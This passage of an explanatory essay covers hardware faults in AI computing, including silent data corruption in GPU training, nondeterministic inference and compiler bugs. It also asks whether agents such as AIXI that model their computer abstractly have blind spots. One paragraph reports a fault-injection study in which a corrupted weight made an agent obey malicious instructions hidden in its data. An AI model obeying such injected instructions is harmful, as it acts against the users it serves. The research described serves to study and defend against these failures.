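Here f_c is the clock frequency, f_d is how often the outside signal changes, and T_w is the width of the window around a clock tick in which a change can cause trouble. Suppose τ and T_w are both 50 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 GHz, and the signal changes 100 million times a second. If the circuit has one nanosecond to settle, it fails about every 97 seconds. A second clock period of settling time raises the time between failures to about 1,500 years, and a third raises it to about 700 billion years.

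A computer could instead wait for the circuit to settle, however long that takes. Lamport notes that the average wait would be short, but most computers start each instruction on a tick of a fixed clock and so can't wait indefinitely. The problem rarely arises inside the machine, because the clock ensures that circuits read a register only after it has settled.

The history of the problem gives some support to the blind-spot view. According to Lamport, it went unrecognized for years because engineers did not believe that their binary circuits could produce "1/2's". The digital description misled them even though they were experts on the hardware. But once they understood the cause, they could deal with the problem using a formula with five quantities and an extra clock period or two. Software running on these circuits does not need to represent a voltage of one half, provided that somebody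 has worked out how long the circuit must wait.

### Faults that restoration leaves in place

Restoration corrects a bit's voltage but does not fix a wrong bit. The cell that the neutron flipped in the warehouse agent's memory held a 1 at a normal voltage, and every later gate passed it on cleanly. Restoration can even strengthen an error by turning a disturbance just past the threshold into a full-strength wrong digit. To catch a wrong bit whose voltage is normal, a system needs redundant data, such as check bits stored next to the number or a repeat of the calculation.

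When a signal arrives too late for the clock tick, the stored bit is also a valid 0 or 1, because it has the old value. *Noise limited computational speed* points out that noise can contribute to this by shifting the moment when a changing voltage crosses a gate's threshold, and can also push the voltage back across afterwards. A faster clock leaves less time to absorb such delays.

Manufacturing defects can fix a wire permanently at one value. A wire accidentally connected to the power supply, for example, always carries an electrically clean 1. The defective Facebook processor core likewise passed on a wrong number as a clean signal. Milder defects leave a circuit working but reduce its margin. The weakened memory cells that Van Brandt and colleagues simulated all had positive noise margins, so a standard static test would have classed them as functional, even though they lost their bits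 within about a millisecond. Such cells are rare, but even a small 32-kilobyte memory has 262,144 cells, so a designer must expect some of them to be weak.

Wear has similar effects on a chip that left the factory working properly. Over years of use, transistors switch more slowly and at slightly different voltages, which uses up both the noise margin and the spare time before each clock tick. Because error rates depend steeply on the margin, a slow physical change can lead to a sudden rise in errors. The thermal noise formula does not include defects, late signals, particle strikes or aging, so an estimate of one error in 25,000 years is a poor guide to how often a real chip goes wrong. Engineers have to measure that by counting errors on working machines.

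## How often AI hardware departs from its program

Companies that train large AI models are well placed to count such errors, because one training run can last weeks and use thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Several companies have published figures for silent data corruption, but they measured different things.

In July 2025, Meta put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. The earlier figure for soft errors (transient faults) was one per million. Meta attributes the increase to denser silicon in AI chips. Both figures are faults per device, not the share of calculations that are wrong, and Meta doesn't say what period they cover or how it counted the faults. A soft error corrupts one value once, but a defective GPU can keep producing wrong results for months, so the difference in the number of wrong results may be much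 more than a thousandfold.

If one GPU in a thousand is defective, a job on 16,000 GPUs should include about 16 defective ones, while a job on a single GPU has a 99.9% chance of running on a sound one.

Silent data corruption occurs regularly in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta blamed it for six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, a language model, on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Most of Llama 3's interruptions had other causes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a failure about every 2.78 hours and attributes roughly 1.4% of failures to silent corruption.

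Six interruptions in about 21 million GPU-hours is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. That count includes only corruption that stopped the run and that engineers then identified. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the corruption such counts miss, which checked calculations during training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One check tests matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. Multiplying matrix A by matrix B and then adding up each row of the result should give the same numbers as adding up each row of B first and then multiplying A by those sums. Other checks compare the results of calculations that training already performs twice.

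In 35 million GPU-hours, the team found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours overall, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs and one every 220 years on a single GPU. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since the team ran the matrix check on only a sample of operations and later found another faulty GPU by other means. The rate fell as engineers removed bad GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second.

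Every fault the team detected recurred on the same device, so none looked like a cosmic ray strike. One was a flipped bit in GPU memory that the error-correcting code had failed to catch.

### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training work, and 13 had disrupted live training. The team confirmed defects by running the same work on the suspect GPU and a healthy one and comparing the results bit by bit.

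Many of the defects developed as the GPUs aged. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the cases ByteDance confirmed. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

The errors also depended on the data. One GPU multiplied matrices incorrectly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and its results were off by less than 0.001. In tests, four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication all gave correct results in the 16-bit formats common in AI training, but each failed in a 32-bit or 64-bit format. When the researchers replayed the work that had exposed each defect, the share of replays with an error ranged from one in 100 million to 100%.

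A faulty GPU can look like a software bug. In one case, ByteDance's engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The first two showed sudden jumps in the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The third and fourth ran normally, then the jumps returned at different points in later runs. A bug in the code would normally cause a failure at the same point each time. In another case, a GPU miscalculated while preparing data for a later operation, and the program crashed at a line of code that was correct. The GPUs' sensors didn't help identify the faults, because temperatures, clock speeds and error counters looked the same on faulty and healthy devices.

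Standard tests each missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. The manufacturer's diagnostic tools caught 30%, a popular stress test called GPU-Burn caught 20%, and a program that searches for inputs likely to expose faults caught 37.5%. Most of these GPUs had already passed earlier screening, so the figures understate how well the tests work on new hardware. Lei and colleagues make the same point about their own machines, where the manufacturer's tests caught two of eight faulty ones, compared with about 70% in an earlier study.

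ByteDance now uses a tool, SDCHunter, that splits a cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of their results. If the fingerprints differ, engineers remove the suspect machines and replay the work in more detail to find the bad GPU. The tool has handled 40 incidents and identified 40 defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that it found every confirmed case, but confirmed cases exclude any defect that no method detected. When they injected artificial errors, it caught 91% of them.

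Inspecting hardware closely can make its faults harder to detect. When the team added code to record intermediate results, two GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the extra work changed the timing. Similarly, one machine studied by Ma and colleagues gave wrong results at every training step under light monitoring, but only rarely when they compared its results after each part of the calculation.

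### What the errors look like

Training adjusts a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Each step begins with a forward pass, which computes predictions and the loss. A backward pass then computes gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, an optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. A hardware error can occur at any of these points.

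*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes how Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates to learn what such errors look like. In each run, they held one wire at 0 or 1 and compared the output with that of a fault-free simulation. Running 63 small test programs this way took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 600 million corrupted values. Half of these were zeros, often because a fault in the control circuits had stopped a calculation. Another 48% were ordinary but wrong numbers. Only 1% were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the special values that training software commonly checks for.

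That 1% is a share of corrupted values, not of faults. One fault can corrupt many values, and a single NaN can spread through later calculations until training stops. Checks for NaN may therefore catch much more than 1% of faults.

Among the ordinary wrong numbers, fewer than 40% had just one flipped bit. The low-order bits also flipped more often. A flipped bit's position affects the size of the error because computers store fractional numbers much like scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and a mantissa for the digits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10^38.

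In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models, to test which bits matter. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Exponent bits also flipped least often in a simulated GPU, so many real bit flips are probably harmless to training.

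The frequency of faults also made a large difference. Without faults, the team's smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. The loss was the same with faults in one step out of a thousand, but rose to 4.33 with faults in one step out of a hundred, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with faults in every step. In a longer test with faults chosen for their strong effects, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests, well above those of real clusters.

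### Damage behind a normal loss curve

Ma and colleagues tested 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using a compiler that fixed the order of every instruction, so any difference had to come from the hardware. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from one part of the forward pass were wrong. Three machines produced no errors in that test. The error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their true size.

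Models trained on healthy and faulty machines had nearly identical loss curves, but their weights drifted apart. On one machine, the drift began only after about 450 steps. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds even though some machines made far more errors than others. This is probably because a first error leaves the two models with slightly different weights, which produce different gradients at the next step, so the gap widens even without further hardware errors.

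The loss does not reveal this drift because many different sets of weights predict text equally well. Training on healthy hardware can also produce different weights that perform about equally well. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematics questions, changing the order of the training data altered 57% of its answers, while faulty hardware altered at most 42%. Accuracy barely changed in most cases. However, one model's loss jumped near the end of training on a reading task, and its final accuracy was zero, compared with 91% on healthy hardware. Other models recovered from similar jumps earlier in training.

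Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, studied permanent defects on a larger scale. They simulated faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replayed these patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training small language models. Across 7,664 runs, between 57% and 76% ended with a model as good as one trained without faults, depending on the model and number format. The results for the smaller model were:

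| Number format | Unchanged quality | Changed quality | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs crashed most often but almost never finished with a worse model that looked normal, which helps anyone trying to notice faults. The percentages depend on the mix of fault rates the researchers chose, so they do not predict how often a real defective GPU will ruin a model. When faults occurred in at most 1% of steps, model quality was indistinguishable from normal.

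In some runs, the weights steadily diverged while the loss stayed normal, as Ma and colleagues also found. When Tyagi and colleagues gave the resulting models language tests, the models scored measurably worse than those trained without faults. This is less reassuring than the result on mathematics questions, where faulty hardware had much the same effect as reordering the data. The difference may be because the simulated defects occurred throughout a full training run.

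### Why some errors fade

The effect of an error depends partly on where it enters the model. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in different parts of small language models and compared the largest change in the loss with the change that remained at the end of training.

Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight earlier words when predicting the next one. The model compares a query for the current word with a key for each earlier word, converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to combine the words' values, which carry their content. An error in a value can produce an enormous number that passes directly to later layers, making the training loss jump. Later layers rescale such numbers, and subsequent training steps without errors repair most of the damage.

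An error in a query or key, by contrast, hardly changes the loss at first. However large the wrong score is, no attention share can exceed one, so the numbers that follow look normal. But the model has attended to the wrong words, and its weights are updated based on that mistake. These errors caused some of the smallest immediate changes in the loss and some of the largest final ones. Xia and colleagues propose computing queries and keys twice and checking the other parts for unusual values. In their tests on two larger models, this kept training close to normal and took between 1.7% and 6.8% more time.

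An error in the backward pass can affect several later updates because the optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients. Most training software limits the overall size of the gradients, which prevents the worst jumps. But if one gradient is infinite, the limit scales all the others to zero, and the whole step is wasted.

The studies disagree about whether errors do more harm in the forward or the backward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass did little lasting harm, whereas Tyagi and colleagues found them among the most damaging. Altenbernd's team used one GPU, while Tyagi's used 16. With 16 GPUs, the software averages the weight gradients across all of them, which dilutes an error from any one GPU, but errors in the forward pass act before the averaging. This explains why errors in the weight gradients did less harm in the larger setup, but not why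 forward-pass errors did more. That may be because Tyagi's team corrupted whole patches of values, while Altenbernd's flipped single bits.

### Wrong outputs from working hardware

An AI system can also depart from its intended program even when every chip works correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and caused the system to choose lower-quality responses too often.

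One of the bugs was hidden in the compiler for TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. On 25 August, Anthropic changed the code that selects among the most likely tokens. The change triggered the bug, so the chips received instructions that did not match the source code. Anthropic confirmed the problem in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others. It could not reproduce the bug in one of these, Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too. It also replaced the fast, approximate selection method with an exact one.

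These bugs were hard to notice for much the same reason as faulty GPUs. Anthropic found the first complaints difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. But the bugs affected far more outputs than hardware faults are likely to. According to a status notice quoted by Willison (2025), one bug degraded "a small percentage" of requests to Sonnet 4 for a month. Even a tenth of a percent would be a very high rate for hardware faults. An agent could not have predicted the compiler bug from its own source code, even with a model of the chip's voltages.

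Rounding can change outputs without any bug. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but their results also depend on the order of addition.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines showed that a language model can give different answers to identical prompts even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. Servers process requests from several users in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can slightly change how the results are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows then changes too.

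The same calculation can give different answers when the order of operations changes, even though each addition follows the processor's specification exactly. An abstract description can predict the answer if it includes rounding, the order of operations and the other requests in the batch. The agent normally can't see those requests, so other people's prompts affect its output without being part of its input. An agent that repeated a calculation and got a different answer might wrongly conclude that its hardware was faulty. Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of operations. ByteDance did this during training to compare GPUs bit by bit, and Zheng and colleagues found that it changed the speed by less than 0.01%.

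### From wrong numbers to wrong conclusions

These studies counted faulty devices, corrupted values and training incidents, or tested finished models on fixed sets of questions. None measured how often a hardware error changes an agent's conclusions. Meta warns that once a model is in service, a defective chip can give wrong results to thousands of users and bypass privacy rules, but it doesn't say how often this happens.

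At the ByteDance rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, an agent that runs on eight GPUs for a month (5,760 GPU-hours) has about a 0.3% chance of at least one incident. Many incidents would not change the agent's output. This rough estimate assumes that answering questions strains a GPU about as much as training does, which none of these studies tested.

The incidents would also cluster on faulty GPUs. Most agents would run for years on healthy GPUs without an incident, but on the faulty ones that Lei and colleagues studied, errors recurred after anywhere from a few seconds to several days.

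Hardware errors during training raise a different problem because they end up in the weights. A perfect machine given a copy of those weights will run them exactly as stored, and a check of its hardware will find no fault. The model that Ma and colleagues trained to an accuracy of zero would fail the same way on any computer.

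## The argument that abstract reasoners have systematic blind spots

People often reach wrong conclusions and correct them later. According to the blind-spot argument, an agent that describes its computer purely as an abstract machine can never correct some of its errors, however much evidence it sees. The argument has four premises:

1. The computer can reach physical states in which its abstract description is wrong.
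2. An agent whose hypotheses all describe fault-free abstract machines gives those states probability zero.
3. Bayesian learning never raises a probability of zero.
4. Some of those states affect the agent's goals.

Rowhammer and the faulty GPUs at ByteDance already show that computers reach such states. The claim about learning follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after the agent has seen evidence e:

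P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

If P(h) is zero, the result is zero whatever the evidence. Even a very small positive probability leads to a different outcome.

### A fault that looks like a theft

Suppose the memory cell that turned 42 into 58 is permanently defective and always reads as 1. The digit it stores is worth 16, so totals of 42, 37 and 45 crates become 58, 53 and 61. A total of 50 already has a 1 in that place and stays correct. After each delivery the driver reports how many crates were on the truck, and whenever the total was altered, the agent finds that 16 seem to be missing.

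The agent considers two explanations. It gives theft a probability of one in 1,000, and assumes that a thief would take from 1 to 20 crates each time, with every number equally likely. It gives a defective cell that adds 16 a probability of one in a million. After one shortage of 16, theft is still 50 times as likely as the defect. But the defect would always cause a shortage of exactly 16, so each further shortage of 16 multiplies its odds against theft by 20. After three such shortages the defect is 8 times as likely as theft, and after five it is 3,200 times as likely.

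If the agent assigns the defect zero probability, the same shortages will make it certain of theft. If it considers more detailed hypotheses about thieves, it will conclude that the thief always takes 16 crates. Once an order for 50 arrives complete, it will conclude that the thief leaves certain orders alone. It may then hire a guard. If it later happens to store its totals in another part of memory, the shortages will stop, and the agent will conclude that the guard stopped them.

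An observation that contradicted every hypothesis would at least reveal a problem, because P(e) would be zero and Bayes' rule would be undefined. That rarely happens, since the outside world is complicated enough to explain almost any mismatch.

The harm from such a mistake depends on whether the fault recurs. After a single neutron strike, an agent that correctly blamed the neutron would probably order its next truck the same way as before. A defective cell, by contrast, causes a wrong order whenever its digit should be 0, and an agent that misdiagnoses it also pays for the guard. Every fault the ByteDance team detected during training recurred on the same device, so the premise that some faults matter to an agent's goals is plausible, even though many change nothing important.

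### Realizability

The warehouse agent lacks realizability, because the true state of its memory is not among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins that shows why theorists like to assume realizability. If the process that generates the observations is among the agent's hypotheses, and every hypothesis starts with a positive probability, the agent's predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities. An agent whose hypotheses leave out the true process has no such guarantee.

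An agent with such a blind spot can still predict fairly well. MIRI compares hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. If the agent starts by giving an expert probability p, its total log loss will exceed that expert's by at most log(1/p), however long it runs. Log loss is the logarithm of one over the probability given to what actually happened. For a p of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. So if the warehouse agent's hypotheses include a thief who takes 16 crates from certain orders, it will soon predict its shortages almost as well as if it knew about the defective cell.

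This result guarantees only good prediction. According to MIRI, without realizability an agent's probabilities can oscillate forever and may not be calibrated. Its estimates of averages and hidden variables may be bad, and it may fail to identify what causes what.

A coin example shows how the oscillation arises. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails drifts up and down without settling. Whenever heads are 12 ahead, the agent is more than 99% sure that the coin favours heads. At some later point tails will be 12 ahead, and the agent will be just as sure that it favours tails.

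The warehouse agent is wrong about a hidden variable (what its memory cell contains) and about a cause (it believes that the guard ended the shortages). Its predictions stay accurate only until something changes the real cause, as happened when it moved its totals.

### Programs that include the faults

The premise about probability zero is the weakest of the four. An agent that considers only abstract machines can still give hardware faults a nonzero probability, because an abstract machine can simulate the physics of a real computer. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) states that, according to current physics, programs with random steps are adequate to model our universe. If so, a list of all such programs includes one that simulates the warehouse computer down to its memory cells. It also includes much shorter programs, such as one in which a stored digit changes with a probability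 of one in a billion, and the agent can learn that the digit changes without knowing why.

With a prior like AIXI's, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's initial probability. If a program that describes the defective cell is 100 bits longer than one that describes the theft, the defect starts out about 10^30 times less likely. But each shortage of exactly 16 crates favours the defect by a factor of 20, or about 4.3 bits, so 24 shortages are enough to make it the more likely explanation.

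*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a more general bound. When a universal prior predicts a deterministic, computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Changing the programming language used to measure that length changes the number of errors only by a constant.

For an agent with a rich enough prior, the blind spot therefore comes from limited computing power and data. No real computer can evaluate every program, so a practical agent considers only some of them, and its designers or its training determine whether those programs account for faults. Data are also scarce. At the rate that ByteDance measured, an agent on eight GPUs would wait about 27 years on average for its first incident, so it would learn much more from published error rates than from its own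 experience.

An agent that chooses its own actions may also avoid the evidence it needs. Meulemans and colleagues describe a "dogmatic prior", which makes an agent nearly certain that it will never receive another reward if it departs from a particular way of acting. If that way of acting brings a reasonable reward, the agent sticks to it and never discovers its mistake. A warehouse agent with such a belief about moving its totals would never make the move that could expose the defective cell. Adding exploration alleviates the problem. MIRI mentions Thompson sampling, which makes the agent's actions somewhat random and has a proven long-run guarantee, but the guarantee again assumes realizability.

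### AIXI and the anvil problem

AIXI considers every computable environment, so a short list of hypotheses is not its problem. Its blind spot comes from the way it plans. For an agent that will act only twice, the rule for choosing the first action, a₁, is:

a₁ = argmax over a₁ of Σ_e₁ max over a₂ of Σ_e₂ (r₁ + r₂) × ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are what the agent perceives after each action, r₁ and r₂ are the accompanying rewards, and ξ is the probability given by AIXI's weighted mix of computable environments. The inner "max" expresses AIXI's assumption that it will take the best available action later. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* points out that AIXI keeps this assumption even when its implementation will predictably be destroyed or changed.

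The name comes from a thought experiment in which AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI can model that computer as an object, including its weight, its temperature and the damage an anvil would do. But it cannot conclude that the damage would make it choose its next action badly, because its formula assumes that it will choose well.

AIXI can represent its own end, however, because its hypotheses include programs that produce a finite series of percepts and then hang. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, an essay defending the theory, says that this can be viewed as death. If AIXI expects an anvil to end its percepts and rewards, it has a reason to avoid anvils. But most real hardware faults are less drastic. The warehouse agent kept running after its memory failed, and AIXI has no hypothesis in which it keeps running but reasons incorrectly.

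Some proposed remedies leave AIXI's formula unchanged. Hutter suggests that a person watch AIXI and lower its reward as soon as it begins to lift the anvil, since punishment would come too late once it had smashed its computer. *The Problem with AIXI* presents this as a way to make AIXI behave like an agent that understands its own vulnerability, without a theoretical breakthrough. However, the trainer must recognize each danger in advance, which is easy for anvils but much harder for silent data corruption.

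The essay in AIXI's defence proposes that AIXI could discover tampering. AIXI knows which actions it chose and may also see what its equipment did. If the two sometimes differ, it will learn that the environment can interfere with its equipment. A slightly extended version could also recompute the best choice for each past step and notice where the action taken was different. Engineers might interfere with its computer in small, harmless ways, so that it could infer that an anvil dropped on the computer would interfere permanently.

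This would let AIXI learn about a fault that alters a command on its way to a robot arm. But the comparison works only if AIXI recomputes the best choice correctly. The theory assumes perfect computation, so every hypothesis still leaves out faults in the recomputation itself.

*responses to all criticisms of aixi* adds that humans survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body were separate, perhaps because evolution compensated by giving them pain. The closest equivalents in a data centre are temperature sensors and error counters, but at ByteDance their readings looked the same on faulty and healthy GPUs. An artificial agent therefore can't count on the kind of warning that pain usually gives people.

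### Treating actions as part of the world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a more direct fix. Standard AIXI treats its actions as free inputs that it doesn't need to explain. A variant called joint AIXI instead considers programs that generate the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence, so it tries to explain its own actions in the same way as its percepts.

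Joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment in which each percept repeats the action just taken. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability its model assigns to the correct percepts shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer. Under standard AIXI's model, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the model includes the copying environment among its hypotheses and doesn't have to predict the actions as well.

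In the proof, an adversary chooses a sequence of actions that no program could generate. Joint AIXI's own policy might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

They also prove that a normalized version of the model learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts. The probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Normalization rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to one. In the universal distribution, they can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. If the model gives 0.45 to a 0 and 0.30 to a 1, normalization divides both by 0.75, which gives 0.6 and 0.4.

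Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, though the question is open. The result therefore offers little help with neutron strikes. Both theorems also concern what the agent can predict. Joint AIXI is still by definition the best policy given its predictions, so its reasoning never fails. The negative theorem does show that an agent can lose something by including itself in its model of the world.

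Another line of work tries to restore realizability by letting AIXI include itself among its hypotheses. The agent and its environments can use a "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach but note that the resulting agent still needs unlimited computing power.

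Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. These agents can correctly model a world that contains other agents like themselves. However, Meulemans and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the environment modifies an agent's policy. A neutron strike on the agent's hardware can modify its policy, so even this theory of embedded agents does not cover such hardware faults.

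### Agents that their environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, do include them. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then alter both. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. An ideal outside computer still runs the program. In the second step, they remove that computer too, so that the environment performs all of the agent's computation. The value of such an agent is:

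V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) × [γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)]

Here π_t is the state of the agent at time t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces this state given the earlier ones. The function u measures how good the history is, and γ_t is the weight given to time t. The formula contains no "max". Someone chooses the best initial program, π₁, of up to a certain length, and from then on the environment determines everything the agent does. A flipped bit is one of the changes that can occur under ρ.

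Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take great risks if it does not recognize that something outside it could alter its computer or memory. But their definition of the best agent does not require it to model its hardware. The best agent is the program with the highest value, and it reasons about itself only as far as that is useful.

One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to the states of their eight neighbours. The agent is a block of cells that must protect a critical pattern, its "heart", from moving patterns called gliders. If gliders are common, a good program may need to learn how to avoid them. If they are very rare, a program that ignores them might do better because it can use its limited space for something else.

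To find the best program, a designer would have to know ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we "greatly lack insight" into it. MIRI objects that their definition of intelligence relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who stands outside the world and selects the agent. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. In the paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares also point out that when a self-modifying agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment, naive approaches based on formal logic can let it put off an important task forever.

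In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents that occupy a finite part of an unbounded environment, again with the Game of Life as an example. The size of an agent's internal state limits its capacity, so no agent, however large, can produce every pattern of behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that agents do worse at one goal, "interactivity", if they stop learning. This goal rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

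Every embedded agent has to leave things out of its model, so it takes a specific argument to show that leaving out the hardware does more harm than other omissions. Lewandowski and colleagues don't provide one. Their proof that their agent interacts with its environment like an ordinary learner assumes that the outside world affects the agent only through its inputs, which excludes events such as a neutron changing its memory directly.

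### When the blind spot is permanent

The original argument holds for an agent with a fixed list of hypotheses that all assume every stored or computed value is correct. Such an agent will blame a recurring fault on something else for as long as it runs. If it also gave a positive probability to the hypothesis that its values are sometimes wrong, it could start learning about the fault without knowing any device physics. A fault model would help it learn faster.

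The argument supports only a weaker claim about an agent that considers a broad range of hypotheses. Such an agent may be slow to recognize faults that are rare, silent or complicated to describe, and it may act on wrong explanations in the meantime. If it also plans as AIXI does, part of the blind spot is permanent, because its formula assumes that it will always choose the best action, and evidence can change the probabilities in the formula but not that assumption.

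Agents built on language models have no explicit list of hypotheses. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* observes that standard training for such models doesn't seem to address embeddedness at all. But these agents learn from text that includes many descriptions of faulty memory and processors, so they are unlikely to treat such faults as impossible. They could still fail to consider a hardware fault as a possible explanation when, for example, 16 crates go missing.

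## The argument that abstract models are adequate

An agent that ignores hardware faults usually loses nothing, because most of its decisions would be the same if it knew about them. The adequacy argument starts from this observation and has four premises:

1. Hardware errors are too rare, and too often harmless, to change most decisions.
2. Once engineers know about a leak, they can summarize it in a small fault model.
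3. Error correction and redundancy handle the remaining errors without the agent's attention.
4. Modelling the physics costs more than it returns.

If the argument's premises are true, an agent can reason about its computer as an abstract machine and leave the hardware to the engineers who maintain it.

### How often a fault changes a decision

At the rate ByteDance measured, an agent on eight GPUs has about a 0.3% chance of an incident in a month, and an incident may do little harm. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested what happens when a fault corrupts the language model behind an agent. In each run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left it corrupted for the whole task. They flipped two because the error-correcting memory in modern GPUs repairs single flips. On a benchmark of smart-home commands,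 accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. An agent with a 0.3% chance of such a fault would lose about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on average. This figure is rough because many faulty GPUs miscalculate but leave the stored weights intact.

Agents also repaired some of the damage in a second benchmark, where they worked in several steps and called outside tools. After a malformed call, an agent sometimes noticed that nothing had changed, or compared its call with the tool's specification, and tried again. The team's main model still completed the user's task in 24% of the runs in which it made a malformed call. No run recovered when the model began to repeat a single token until it reached its output limit, but that failure is easy to notice.

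Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits inside three language models as they answered questions and found that the early layers often corrected an error. Errors did more harm when they occurred while a model was processing the prompt or generating its first token, because all later output depends on both.

The best objection is that averages hide the faults that matter. With some of the faults that Rubey and colleagues injected, the model stayed fluent but took actions that were valid in form and still wrong, such as making an unjustified change to a transaction. The team reran the whole benchmark with one fault that had made an agent obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The success rate of such attacks rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks that involved the chat service Slack. Performance on the ordinary tasks rose slightly, from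 56% to 58%, so a routine test of the agent would not have revealed the problem. But the team chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, and across all the random faults the success rate of attacks hardly changed.

Meta (2025) objects more broadly that training, which some engineers expect to correct its own errors, does not do so adequately in most realistic cases. Meta gives no figures, and most of the faulty training runs that Tyagi and colleagues simulated still produced a good model, so Meta may be too pessimistic. The argument's premise is probably true of most decisions, but that is little reassurance about the few where a mistake would be very harmful.

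### Memory disturbance without device physics

The best evidence that a small fault model can be enough comes from Berger and Naseredini (2026), in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*. They ask whether the ordinary theory of programming languages can describe Rowhammer without any device physics. In that theory, a semantics is a set of rules for how each step of a program changes the memory. The usual rules use two basic operations:

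read: (location, memory) → value

write: (location, value, memory) → memory

A read changes nothing, and a write changes only the location it names. Berger and Naseredini replace these operations with probabilistic ones:

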